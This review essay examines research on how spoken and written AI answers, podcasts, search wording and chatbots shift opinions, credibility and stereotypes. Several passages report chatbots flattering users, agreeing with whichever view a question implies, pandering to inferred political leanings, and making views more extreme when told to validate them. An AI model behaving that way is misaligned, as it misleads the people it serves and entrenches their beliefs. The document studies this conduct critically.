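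### A podcast and a search page

Wang and colleagues gave each of 483 Americans a search page and an AI-generated podcast about the same proposition. Three of the six topics were moderately controversial (cell phone radiation, social networking sites and obesity) and three were highly controversial (abortion, carrying a gun without a permit, and admitting more refugees). About half started with the page and half with the podcast. For each person, both media favoured the proposition, both opposed it, or both were balanced. Participants rated the proposition from −3 to +3 at the start, after the first medium and after the second.

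The podcasts came from NotebookLM, a Google program that turns documents into a conversation between two synthetic voices. These podcasts are much longer than a smart speaker's reply, and they aren't responses to a question. But people hear them in a fixed order, as they do a spoken answer.

About 41% of participants finished with the rating they had started with, whichever medium came first. The other outcomes were also similar.

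| Final rating compared with the first | Podcast first | Search page first |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.6% | 41.2% |
| Stronger in the same direction | 24.3% | 25.8% |
| Weaker | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Crossed to the other side | 17.7% | 15.4% |

### A gap that existed before anyone listened

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people who began with the podcast changed their attitudes more (p = .034). The difference is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = −0.10), and the podcast probably didn't cause it.

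Their statistical model estimates each group's starting rating and how much it changed at each stage. The coefficient they report for sequence, −0.376, means that people due to see the search page first started with ratings of the propositions about 0.4 points lower than people due to hear the podcast first. None of the terms that test whether the two groups then changed by different amounts was significant.

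The researchers acknowledge that sequence "primarily influenced baseline attitudes". But neither medium can influence a rating people give before encountering it. The groups most likely differed by chance from the start, as about one comparison in 30 would at this level of significance. For controversial topics, the researchers do interpret the same kind of coefficient as a difference in starting attitudes.

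They also report larger changes on moderately controversial topics, but their model measures the direction of change, not its size. A simple count modestly supports the finding, since 62.5% of people ended with a different rating on moderately controversial topics, compared with 54.5% on highly controversial ones.

### The slant of the podcast and the slant of the page

A better test for an effect of the podcast is to compare people who received slanted content with people who received balanced content, one stage at a time. Wang and colleagues made eight such comparisons, which the table arranges by the medium people had just used. The last column is the supporting figure minus the opposing one, calculated from unrounded numbers, so a positive gap means that people moved with the slant.

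| Medium just used | Supporting slant | Opposing slant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast, heard first | +0.64 | −0.44 | 1.08 |
| Podcast, heard after the page | +0.17 | −0.51 | 0.68 |
| Search page, read first | −0.16 | +0.35 | −0.51 |
| Search page, read after the podcast | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.12 |

Only two of the eight differences were significant at the .05 level: the +0.64 for a supporting podcast heard first (p = .04) and the −0.51 for an opposing podcast heard after the page (p = .02). If slant had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the eight p-values would fall below .05 about a third of the time, and at least two would about 6% of the time. A standard correction for eight tests would require p < .006, and neither result meets that threshold. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true effect of the supporting podcast could plausibly be from 0.02 to 1.25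 points.

Still, the podcast figures are all in the direction of the slant, while three of the four search page figures are in the opposite direction. This doesn't show that people are easier to sway by ear, because the researchers slanted the two media in different ways. The slanted search page always had five results for each side and changed only their order. It also had a short overview of all ten sources, written by an AI that the researchers did not ask to favour either side. For the podcast, they told NotebookLM to focus on the sources that took one side, which changed the share of each stance.

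This pattern would be expected if the share of content supporting one side matters more than the order in which the content appears, as the experiment by Draws and colleagues also suggested. It is weak evidence about the effect of listening. A fair comparison between listening and reading would have required a page on which most of the results, or most of the text, supported one side.

Participants liked being able to listen to a podcast while cooking or driving, but missed having sources they could use to check what they learned. When asked which they preferred for learning about a topic, 58% chose the podcast and search page together, 24% the podcast alone and 19% the search page alone.

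### The same slant as a summary and as a podcast

A fairer comparison comes from an earlier master's thesis by the same lead researcher. In *How do AI-generated Podcasts Influence the Opinions of Users on Debated Topics?*, Wang (2025) gave people a search page, a written summary or a podcast on nearly the same six topics. NotebookLM produced both the summaries and the podcasts, with similar instructions about which side to focus on, so the text and the audio had roughly the same slant.

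Wang recruited 324 people, gave each of them two topics, and kept 578 sessions after removing inattentive participants.

| Medium | Average time spent | Sessions in which the rating changed | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 43 seconds | 46.9% | 0.82 |
| Written summary | 67 seconds | 46.4% | 0.90 |
| Podcast | 602 seconds | 55.8% | 0.94 |

Ratings moved in the direction of the slant (p < .001), but Wang found no significant difference between hearing and reading (p = .524). That comparison is weak evidence because it used signed changes, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The more informative test, of whether the effect of slant depended on the medium, was also not significant (p = .688).

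The podcast took nine times as long as the summary but was not detectably more persuasive. Perhaps the summary contained the main arguments and the other nine minutes of the podcast added little. People who listened for less than three minutes also changed their views about as much as those who listened for longer, although listeners chose when to stop. The podcast did have the highest share of changed ratings, by about nine percentage points, and with fewer than 200 sessions per medium, the study could have missed a small advantage for speech.

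The results only partly fit Wang's further suspicion that podcasts strengthen views people already hold, which would matter for polarisation. Supporters who heard a supporting podcast became more favourable by 0.22 points on average, while those who saw a supporting search page became less favourable by 0.29. But opponents who heard an opposing podcast moved 0.53 points towards support, whereas reinforcement should have made them more opposed.

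### False answers from a smart speaker

The best evidence that hearing an answer differs from reading it concerns credibility. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) ran two experiments with 399 and 398 people living in Germany. Half read six short answers that looked like search results, one at a time. The other half heard the same words in a voice generated with Amazon's Alexa software. Both groups received one answer per question, which removes the usual difference between a page of links and a single spoken reply.

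The questions covered health risks, simple facts such as the number of bones in the body, and what to do in situations such as meeting a wolf. Half the answers contained false information, including one that recommended feeding the wolf. Participants used a 7-point scale to rate how authentic, believable and accurate each answer seemed.

In the first experiment, listeners gave an average of 5.66 and readers 5.44, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26). The second experiment repeated the first with new participants and produced almost the same difference (d = 0.25). The researchers preregistered both experiments, so the result is fairly solid.

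Most of the difference came from the false answers. The table shows how much higher listeners' ratings were than readers', calculated from the statistical models.

| Answers | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| False | 0.33 | 0.30 |

For true answers, the advantage of speech was too small to distinguish from chance in either experiment. Listeners noticed errors, but they marked false answers down by about 0.2 points less than readers did. Even readers rated false answers above 5 out of 7.

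Gaiser and Utz also varied the source, attributing some answers to a public authority or broadcaster, some to a less reputable website, and some to no one. In both experiments, listeners found answers with no source, which smart speakers often give, as credible as answers from a reputable source. Readers found unattributed answers less credible in the first experiment but not in the second, so it isn't clear that listeners care less about a missing source than readers do.

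Neither experiment measured opinions on a contested question or had participants judge an argument, though a listener who misses a factual error might also fail to notice that an argument for zoos is weak. Participants also played recordings instead of asking questions aloud.

The wider research that Gaiser and Utz review is mixed. In some studies, people found television news more credible than newspapers, while in others they judged online news more favourably as text. In an experiment with messaging apps, people believed videos more than text or audio, with no difference between text and audio.

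Some of the extra credibility may come from the conversational format rather than the voice. A summary posted online, *Participants rated the same text presented in Wikipedia lower than in ChatGPT*, describes an experiment in which people found the same text less credible when it was presented in Wikipedia than when it came from ChatGPT or Alexa. ChatGPT's version was written, so a voice can't explain its advantage. People also enjoyed the written versions more than the spoken one, which counts against the idea that listening is more engaging.

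### Choosing between things heard aloud

Listening can also weaken a persuasive message. In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz describes a series of studies with Vicki Morwitz in which more than 4,000 people read or heard information about products. Listeners tended to be less enthusiastic than readers when the information was good and less harsh when it was bad.

Munz and Morwitz attribute this to memory. Some information makes sense on its own, such as a description of a dictionary as "brand new", but other information needs a comparison. A dictionary with 20,000 entries sounds impressive only to someone who knows that its rival has 10,000. A reader can look back at the other number, but a listener has to remember it while listening to the rest.

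In one experiment, people learned how a multivitamin's ingredients compared with recommended amounts. Readers quickly saw whether it was better or worse than the benchmark, while listeners' ratings stayed closer to the middle. In another, people tried to reorder a snack bar that was unavailable, and the seller offered a replacement with larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most readers accepted it, but listeners were significantly less likely to, apparently because they had trouble recognizing it as an upgrade. Stating the comparison outright helped, for example by saying that the new product had 10 more grams of protein than the old one.

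These were consumer choices, but contested questions often involve comparisons too. Suppose one answer gives the number of animals that zoos have returned to the wild and another gives the number they keep in enclosures. A listener may have forgotten the first figure by the time they hear the second. Both arguments would then have less effect than they would on a page, while an answer that simply says zoos save species from extinction would have the same effect either way.

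The effect of a one-sided answer may therefore depend more on the form of its argument than on whether people hear or read it. A slanted answer made of short, complete claims could persuade at least as well in speech as in print. A careful answer that sets out evidence on both sides could be less effective in speech, because listeners find it hard to compare the evidence.

### The same AI by voice and by text

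Conversational AI makes it easy to compare speech with text, because the same model can give the same arguments in either form. Yet in *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence comparing voice with text as sparse. Their own experiment shows that a spoken AI can shift opinions on a divisive subject, but it has no text group.

Researchers asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Some then talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough. In others, they told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far, or gave it no position. They did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

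| Position given to the AI | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |
| None | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |

The model spoke in both slanted conditions, but it moved people two and a half times as far when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough as when it argued the opposite. The difference is probably due in part to what it said. It introduced new facts or examples in 98% of conversations when arguing the first position and 88% when arguing the second, where it also changed the subject about twice as often. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o already leaned towards the first position, though good arguments for the second may also be harder to find. An assistant can evidently shift opinions even when nobody has assigned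 it a side.

When the AI argued that feminism had not gone far enough, people who initially disagreed changed their views most. Each point closer to "too far" on the scale that someone started added about a quarter of a point to their shift towards "not far enough". A slant that reaches everyone can therefore reduce polarisation while also shifting the average opinion. Participants gave these ratings straight after the conversation, so the results don't show how long either change lasted.

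Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested persuasion by both text and audio. In four-turn conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5 argued against people's initial views on propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid", by text with 32 people and by audio with 24. Both groups changed their beliefs significantly more than a control group that discussed something unrelated (p < .001 for text, p = .002 for audio).

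Moore and colleagues compared each group with the control group, which seems to have had only nine people, but did not report a direct test of audio against text. The smaller p-value for text therefore does not mean that text persuaded more. With 32 and 24 people in the two groups, a direct test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, far larger than the effect Gaiser and Utz found. The audio group could also read a transcript on the screen during the conversation.

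Some comparisons measure outcomes other than opinions. In *Future You* (2025), people talked with an AI version of their future self by text, by voice or through an animated figure. The three forms had equivalent psychological and emotional effects, but text conversations dealt more with careers and practical advice. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) covers 957 sessions in which students debated the same AI opponent by voice or text. Voice sessions were associated with more divergent ideas, but the students chose the form each time and may have chosen to speak when they had more ideas to discuss.

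A fair test of whether speech is more persuasive than text has to let both groups reply or neither, because being able to reply can make an AI more persuasive even without a voice. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, written conversations with an AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages that people only read. Comparing a talking assistant with a page of text would therefore mix the effect of the voice with the effect of being able to reply.

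### Confidence and warmth in a voice

Ji and colleagues noted that a confident or doubtful tone can change how believable spoken information seems. A warm or lively voice may work differently. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a text chatbot with two spoken versions, one engaging and one neutral. People disclosed more about themselves to the engaging voice than to the neutral one, but they disclosed the most to the text chatbot and wrote to it with more emotion. Speech therefore does not automatically make people feel closer to a system, and disclosing more to a system is different from believing it.

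Sounding like an authority may not make an answer more persuasive either. In the text conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed, people changed their minds less when the AI appealed to authority more, for instance by citing a doctor. The association was barely significant with only 32 people, but a set of 750 written debates showed the same pattern. These results concern wording, and an authoritative tone of voice could have a different effect.

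Most of the comparisons described here used one synthetic voice or one pair of voices. Their results may partly reflect how confident, pleasant or familiar those voices sounded, or whether listeners heard them as male or female. To separate the effect of speech from the effect of a particular voice, researchers would need to test several voices and check whether the difference from text appears with all of them.

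### Why hearing might matter

Listening could change the effect of an answer in at least three ways. Listeners may check the answer less, because following speech takes effort and they can't go back over it. They may trust it more, because a voice makes the exchange feel social. Or they may understand less of it, which would make any argument less persuasive. The psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly explored this last possibility in the 1970s.

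Utz favours a combination of the first two explanations. In conversation, people tend to assume that what they hear is true and do not ask for sources, and inconsistencies are easier to spot in written text. Both fit the finding that listeners were more forgiving of false answers. But if a voice made people more trusting in general, it should have raised the scores of true answers about as much as those of false ones. It raised them only about a third as much, which suggests that listeners checked the answers less. The evidence isn't decisive, because true answers already scored high and had less room to rise.

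Weaker understanding could also explain why listeners missed errors, but it would probably have made them less sure of true answers too, and they rated those no lower than readers did. Weaker understanding is a much better explanation for the multivitamin and snack bar results, where listeners reacted less strongly to both good and bad information. The difference may lie in the material, since a list of ingredients and recommended amounts is harder to follow than a single sentence about wolves.

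Any of these explanations could be true even if speech doesn't change opinions more than text overall. Listeners would be more easily persuaded by weak arguments if they checked less, but less easily persuaded by complicated ones if they understood less, so the two effects could cancel out on average. That might be why Wang found no difference between summaries and podcasts, though the study was also too small to detect a slight one.

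The explanations make different predictions about how the share of answers on each side affects opinions. If listeners don't check the quality of arguments, three weak PRO answers and one strong CON answer could move them further towards PRO than the same answers would move readers. If listeners understand and remember less, the same answers should move them less than readers, whichever side has the stronger case. A researcher could test this by giving people the same four answers as text or speech, varying the share of answers on each side and the strength of the arguments, and asking afterwards what they had understood.

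Such an experiment would have to be large. If the difference between hearing and reading were a quarter of a standard deviation, as it was for credibility, about 250 listeners and 250 readers would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were only a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, and even more to find out whether the difference depended on the strength of the arguments.

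## One-sided questions and answers that agree with the asker

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the slant of the answers. In ordinary use, the wording of a question can influence it too. A sceptic who asks, "Why is renewable energy inefficient?" may hear only reasons for inefficiency, while an enthusiast who asks why renewable energy works so well may hear only reasons it works well. If both become surer of their views, they have polarised, even though the system favours neither side.

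If both people asked a neutral question, such as "How efficient is renewable energy compared with other sources?", they would get the same answer. The loop therefore works only if people's beliefs affect how they word their questions, the wording affects the answers, and the answers move people further in the direction they already leaned. There is good evidence that wording affects answers, but much less that the whole loop moves people's opinions further apart.

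### How a belief gets into a search

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered, with 9,906 participants. The researchers first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics and what search they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated how one-sided each search was. For example, "caffeine health risks" is one-sided, while "caffeine health effects" is neutral.

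In a separate set of experiments, the researchers chose the wording and randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite Google searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". They then asked people about their beliefs. The last column of the table shows the gap between the two groups' beliefs in standard deviations.

| Topic | People's own searches that leaned to one side | Correlation between belief and wording | Gap after opposite searches |
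|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Economic impact of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Social impact of bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Most searches were neutral, and people's beliefs explained only about 2% to 6% of the variation in wording. But one-sided searches had a substantial effect on the people who made them, and could even affect their behavior. Among 346 students, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

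People's beliefs were more closely related to the wording of their searches (a correlation of 0.34) when they picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they already believed, so most of the slant was probably unintentional.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search could suggest an answer regardless of the results. They gave 251 people different searches about caffeine but secretly showed them all the same balanced results. Beliefs afterwards did not differ between the groups, so the effect of one-sided searches on beliefs came from the results.

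Chatbots had a similar effect. When 774 people read ChatGPT-3.5's replies to the opposite wordings, the gap was about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. The gap appeared even though the replies acknowledged the other side. One about caffeine's benefits, for instance, warned that too much could cause insomnia. A 30-word spoken answer might have to omit that warning.

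### The whole loop in one experiment

Leung and Urminsky tested all the steps together with 751 people, using caffeine as the topic. Everyone rated caffeine's health effects and wrote a search query. Some then searched with their own query, while others had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Afterwards, everyone rated its health effects again.

People's earlier beliefs predicted their later ones more strongly when they searched in their own words than when they used the balanced search. Two people who started 2 points apart would end up, on average, about 1.3 points apart after searching in their own words (regression slope 0.64) and 1.1 points apart after the balanced search (slope 0.55). The slant of the wording accounted for only about 7% of the relationship between earlier and later beliefs.

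One-sided searches in this experiment limited how far people's views converged, but did not drive them apart. Some of the convergence may also be the usual drift of extreme ratings towards the middle. Leung and Urminsky mostly describe the harm similarly, as a failure to update beliefs. They chose caffeine partly because people's views on it are easy to change, and they expect broader search results to help less on politically polarised topics.

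### Broader results or a reminder

A system could prompt people to reconsider their wording, or it could return broader results whatever they ask. Having people search again did not help in an experiment with 130 participants. In another experiment, with 431 participants, researchers asked some people to consider, before searching, how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. Without this prompt, people who searched for caffeine's benefits ended up 1.67 points more positive about caffeine than those who searched for its risks. With the prompt, the gap was 0.87 points.

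This prompt removed nearly half of the gap, a considerable effect for a single question, although Leung and Urminsky conclude that such prompts have limited value and Scientific American described their effect as small.

Broader results worked more consistently. In one experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Some received the most relevant answer and others an answer that covered several perspectives, both limited to about 250 words. The broader answers left people 0.58 points more positive about ageing, and people found them just as useful and relevant. A search engine that alternated ordinary and broader results had a similar effect on beliefs about caffeine.

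These last experiments compared average beliefs, so they don't show whether people with opposing views came closer together. Leung and Urminsky also never tested a prompt against broader results in the same experiment. Broader results have the practical advantage of requiring no effort from the user.

The 250-word answers would be hard to use in speech because each would last nearly two minutes at the speed of the synthetic voice in the SenseSeek recordings. An assistant could instead broaden the question before it searches, which is much simpler than trying to model and counter a listener's self-chosen bubble. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy, although it did not treat every one-sided query this way.

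### Chatbots that take the asker's side

A chatbot can also tell people what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether movies are getting longer, "or is it just me?" A chatbot is likely to agree, and just as likely to agree if the person asks whether movies are getting shorter. This happens partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.

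In *Confirming Our Biases*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 160 prompts on ten topics. Each prompt stated a belief, for instance that abortion is totally justified, and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. Some prompts also told the model to support or challenge the belief. The models tended to go along with the prompt, even on factual subjects such as physics and mathematics. Asking for a yes or no makes agreement easy to count, but it discourages the qualified answers people might otherwise get.

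Chatbots may agree with people who haven't stated their beliefs. In *AI Pandering*, language models played users with different political outlooks and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show whether such answers change people's minds.

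### The generative echo chamber experiments

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao tested whether people ask a chatbot more one-sided questions than they ask a search engine. Their first experiment had 115 American participants. The topics were universal health care, student loan forgiveness and federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit cooperation with immigration authorities.

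Each participant ran at least three searches on one topic and wrote a short essay about it. Some used a conventional search page, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without references. Both systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and nine neutral. Participants rated their attitude before and after on a 6-point scale, then judged two new articles, one that agreed with their initial view and one that opposed it.

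For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 148 new people and gave them a chatbot biased towards or against their existing view. They compared these people with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbot in the first experiment. The paper's introduction gives the total as 213, but the groups add up to 223.

In the table, the question and essay figures are the percentage that favoured the person's existing view minus the percentage that opposed it. The article figures are the rating of the like-minded article minus the rating of the opposing one.

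| Measure | Search page | Neutral chatbot | Agreeing chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1% | 16% | 43% | 12% |
| Attitude change towards existing view | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences | 35% | 35% | 52% | 16% |
| Agreement with articles | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |
| Trust in articles | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Perceived extremeness of articles | −0.53 | −1.09 | −1.63 | −1.03 |

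People asked the neutral chatbot more one-sided questions than they typed into the search page (p = 0.01). The difference was modest, about half a question per person out of three or four each. People using the search page could also choose which articles to open, and they clicked on an average of 4.5 on their own side and 3.3 on the other. A voice assistant gives its users no links to choose from, so they can be selective only in what they ask.

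In the first experiment, attitude change did not differ significantly between the group that asked more one-sided questions and the other group (p = 0.60), and their essays were equally one-sided. The chatbot had balanced documents and instructions to stay neutral, which may have kept it from giving one-sided answers to one-sided questions.

The researchers also count people's reactions to the two articles as signs of polarisation. By that standard, the neutral chatbot had an effect, because the difference between how much people agreed with the like-minded article and with the opposing one was larger among its users than among search page users. This could matter later if people pay less attention to articles they disagree with. But the two camps' own opinions had not moved apart, so this isn't polarisation in the usual sense.

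The results for the agreeing chatbot come closer to showing the full loop. Its users asked far more one-sided questions, and their attitudes moved 0.27 points further towards the view they already held. However, the difference in attitude change from the neutral chatbot just missed significance (p = 0.053), and the neutral group came from the earlier experiment. Among people recruited for the second experiment, the attitudes of those who used the agreeing chatbot did not change significantly more than the attitudes of those who used the opposing one.

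The opposing chatbot hardly affected the balance of people's questions, although their essays became more balanced. People were also more likely to notice the opposing chatbot's bias. They rated the agreeing chatbot about as fair as the neutral one (p = 0.13).

The agreeing chatbot searched only documents that were neutral or supported the user's view, and it also had instructions to write biased replies. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of slanted information from the effect of an agreeable manner.

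### Flattery and one-sided facts

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026), a preregistered experiment, varied slant and flattery separately. Its topic was ranked-choice voting, a little-known system in which voters rank candidates by preference. The AI gave people information for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone.

Slant had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both had less influence on people who already knew something about ranked-choice voting, just as Epstein's rankings had less influence on voters who knew the candidates. Slant had more influence on people who tend to think of machines as objective but, surprisingly, less on people who trusted AI. Because the researchers assigned the slant at random, regardless of what people already thought, the experiment is evidence about shifts in opinion but provides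 little evidence about polarisation.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did match the answers to people's views. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked with chatbots, mostly about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal health care. Chatbots told to validate people's views made those views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots told to challenge them had the opposite effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that the samples included fairly similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans. If both groups became more extreme, the gap between them grew, so this is the best evidence that an AI that agrees with people can polarise them.

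The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the person's view, while others only expressed agreement or disagreement. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Together with the ranked-choice result, this suggests that a voice assistant can entrench people's views without flattering them. A list of reasons why renewable energy is inefficient might have more effect than praise for the question.

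These chatbots had been instructed to agree, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues also tested ordinary chatbots without such instructions and found no effect on political attitudes.

### Agreeable advice that narrowed the gap

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives the strongest reason to doubt that ordinary chatbots polarise people. In it, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help and others after talking for a few minutes with either an ordinary AI or one instructed to be more agreeable.

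The ordinary AI was sycophantic, and 62% of the points it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than when they had no help. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart. The more agreeable version brought people together less but did not drive them apart.

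People seem to have learned something from the other 38% of the points, since their choices converged more when the AI raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. If so, the result is harder to apply to speech. The AI wrote about 160 words per conversation, enough to include objections even when most of the text supported the person's side. A voice assistant that gives a single 30-word reply to a one-sided question may include no opposing point.

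The decisions also differ from contested political questions. Some had a correct answer, and people probably felt less strongly about choosing between savings and shares than they do about abortion. But the convergence was no weaker for decisions without a correct answer.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) covers political questions more directly, with 4,088 conversations between people and language models about 65 policy questions. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views, and the average change in either direction was roughly 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. Partisan polarisation hardly changed (+0.03, p = 0.71), whereas it had fallen in earlier events where citizens deliberated on the same questions (−0.31, p = 0.02).

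The experiments suggest that a chatbot instructed to take people's side can polarise them, but not that ordinary chatbots do so. Companies could make their chatbots more agreeable, but the evidence on whether customers would want that is mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed the extra-agreeable AI less than the ordinary one and considered it less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, which were on average about as sycophantic as their ordinary AI and had not become more sycophantic over time.

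Short experiments may still miss part of the problem. The loop builds up only if people whose beliefs have grown stronger ask more slanted questions the next time. People asked Sharma, Liao and Xiao's agreeing chatbot many one-sided questions, which suggests that this could happen, but those sessions averaged fewer than four questions. Following people through months of ordinary use would be a better test.

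### Asking aloud

In all these experiments, people typed their questions or read answers to questions that researchers had written. Speech could strengthen the loop if it leads people to ask full questions instead of typing keywords. The question "Why is renewable energy inefficient?" assumes that renewable energy is inefficient, unlike a search for "renewable energy efficiency". Keywords can also be one-sided, such as "caffeine health risks".

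Research on whether people phrase spoken searches differently from typed ones is mostly old and partly contradictory. *The characteristics of voice search* analysed queries to a commercial search engine's mobile app and found that spoken queries were closer to natural language than typed ones and more often sought an answer to a question. The 2019 review *Mobile Information Retrieval* describes spoken queries as longer, but often still far from natural language. However, Kamvar and Beeferman found in Google's logs that longer queries were more likely to be typed than spoken.

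Habit may be part of the explanation. In *Voice Search and Typed Search Performance Comparison on Baidu Search System* (2019), only one of eight participants preferred full sentences when speaking, and she preferred them when typing too. The others said they were used to typing keywords. People who have since become used to talking with AI models may speak to an assistant differently.

These studies compared the length and language of queries, not their slant. Sharma, Liao and Xiao cite somewhat closer evidence from an experiment by Trippas and colleagues, in which people spoke their requests to a human intermediary who ran the searches. These requests were wordier and more subjective than typed queries. But a person can express an opinion and still ask to hear both sides.

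No experiment appears to have tested the whole loop by voice. The podcast listeners in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not ask questions, and people in the planned four-answer experiment would ask aloud but hear the same answers whatever they said. Researchers could adapt Leung and Urminsky's caffeine experiment by having half the participants speak their question and half type it, while everyone hears the answer aloud. Within each half, some people would hear an answer to their own question and others an answer to a neutral version. If asking aloud strengthens the loop, spoken questions should lean further towards people's existing views than typed ones, and the neutral version should make more difference to people who spoke than to people who typed. Letting everyone ask several more questions would show whether the slant grows.

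## Gender, accent and stereotypes in spoken answers

An answer can give both sides of the question about zoos and still reinforce a stereotype, for instance if every zookeeper it mentions is a "he". Stereotypes could get into a spoken answer through its words, the voice that reads it out, or the system's reaction to the asker's voice.

No published study appears to have measured people's stereotypes before and after they used spoken search. The evidence comes instead from studies of written and image search, trust in synthetic voices, and speech models tested without listeners.

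### Counting "he" and "she" in search results

Ji and colleagues warn that a biased system can reinforce stereotypes. They give gender as their example and cite *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems* by Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023). That paper outlines a half-day conference tutorial and contains no measurements of its own. To show that biased results affect people, Bigdeli and colleagues cite the experiment by Draws and colleagues on zoos, obesity and similar topics. That experiment did not concern gender, and its main test found no effect of ranking bias.

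The tutorial draws on studies that measured search results. In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) ran 1,765 questions that mention no gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect", through seven ranking programs, which picked passages from a collection of 8.8 million. They then searched those passages for 32 male words, such as "he" and "man", and 32 female ones. One of their measures is the share of top passages with at least one male word minus the share with at least one female word.

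All seven programs returned more passages with male words than with female words. Among the top five passages, the difference was 3.0 percentage points for BM25, an older method that matches the words of the question, and 5.9 points for a ranker built on Google's language model BERT. A difference of 5.9 points means about one extra passage with male words for every 17 passages heard. The difference is probably smaller for ordinary questions, because the researchers started from questions whose results leaned most strongly towards one gender or the other.

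A passage's male or female lean also doesn't show whether it repeats a stereotype. A passage about a male nurse counts as male even though it goes against the stereotype, and a passage that says women can't do mathematics counts as female. Bigdeli and colleagues acknowledge that most work in the field counts gendered words and overlooks what a document says about gender.

Designers can reduce the imbalance with little loss in ranking quality. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, built a ranker that splits each word's meaning into separate components, then halved the weight of the two components most sensitive to gender. In the top ten passages, the gap between male and female words shrank by about 17%, while a standard score for ranking quality fell by about 3%. Neither study tested whether the results affected their readers.

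### Pictures of wigmakers

The best evidence that search results can change beliefs about gender comes from image searches. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 52 countries. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with greater gender inequality, from about half in Iceland and Finland to about 90% in Hungary and Turkey.

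In a follow-up experiment, 130 Americans saw image results for four occupations that few people know, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). For some occupations 90% of the pictures showed men, and for others 50%. Before seeing the pictures, participants tended to say that a man was more likely than a woman to do each job. When asked again afterwards, they named a woman in 58% of answers if the pictures were balanced and 31% if they were mostly of men. Participants were also more likely to choose a woman from two job candidates after seeing balanced pictures.

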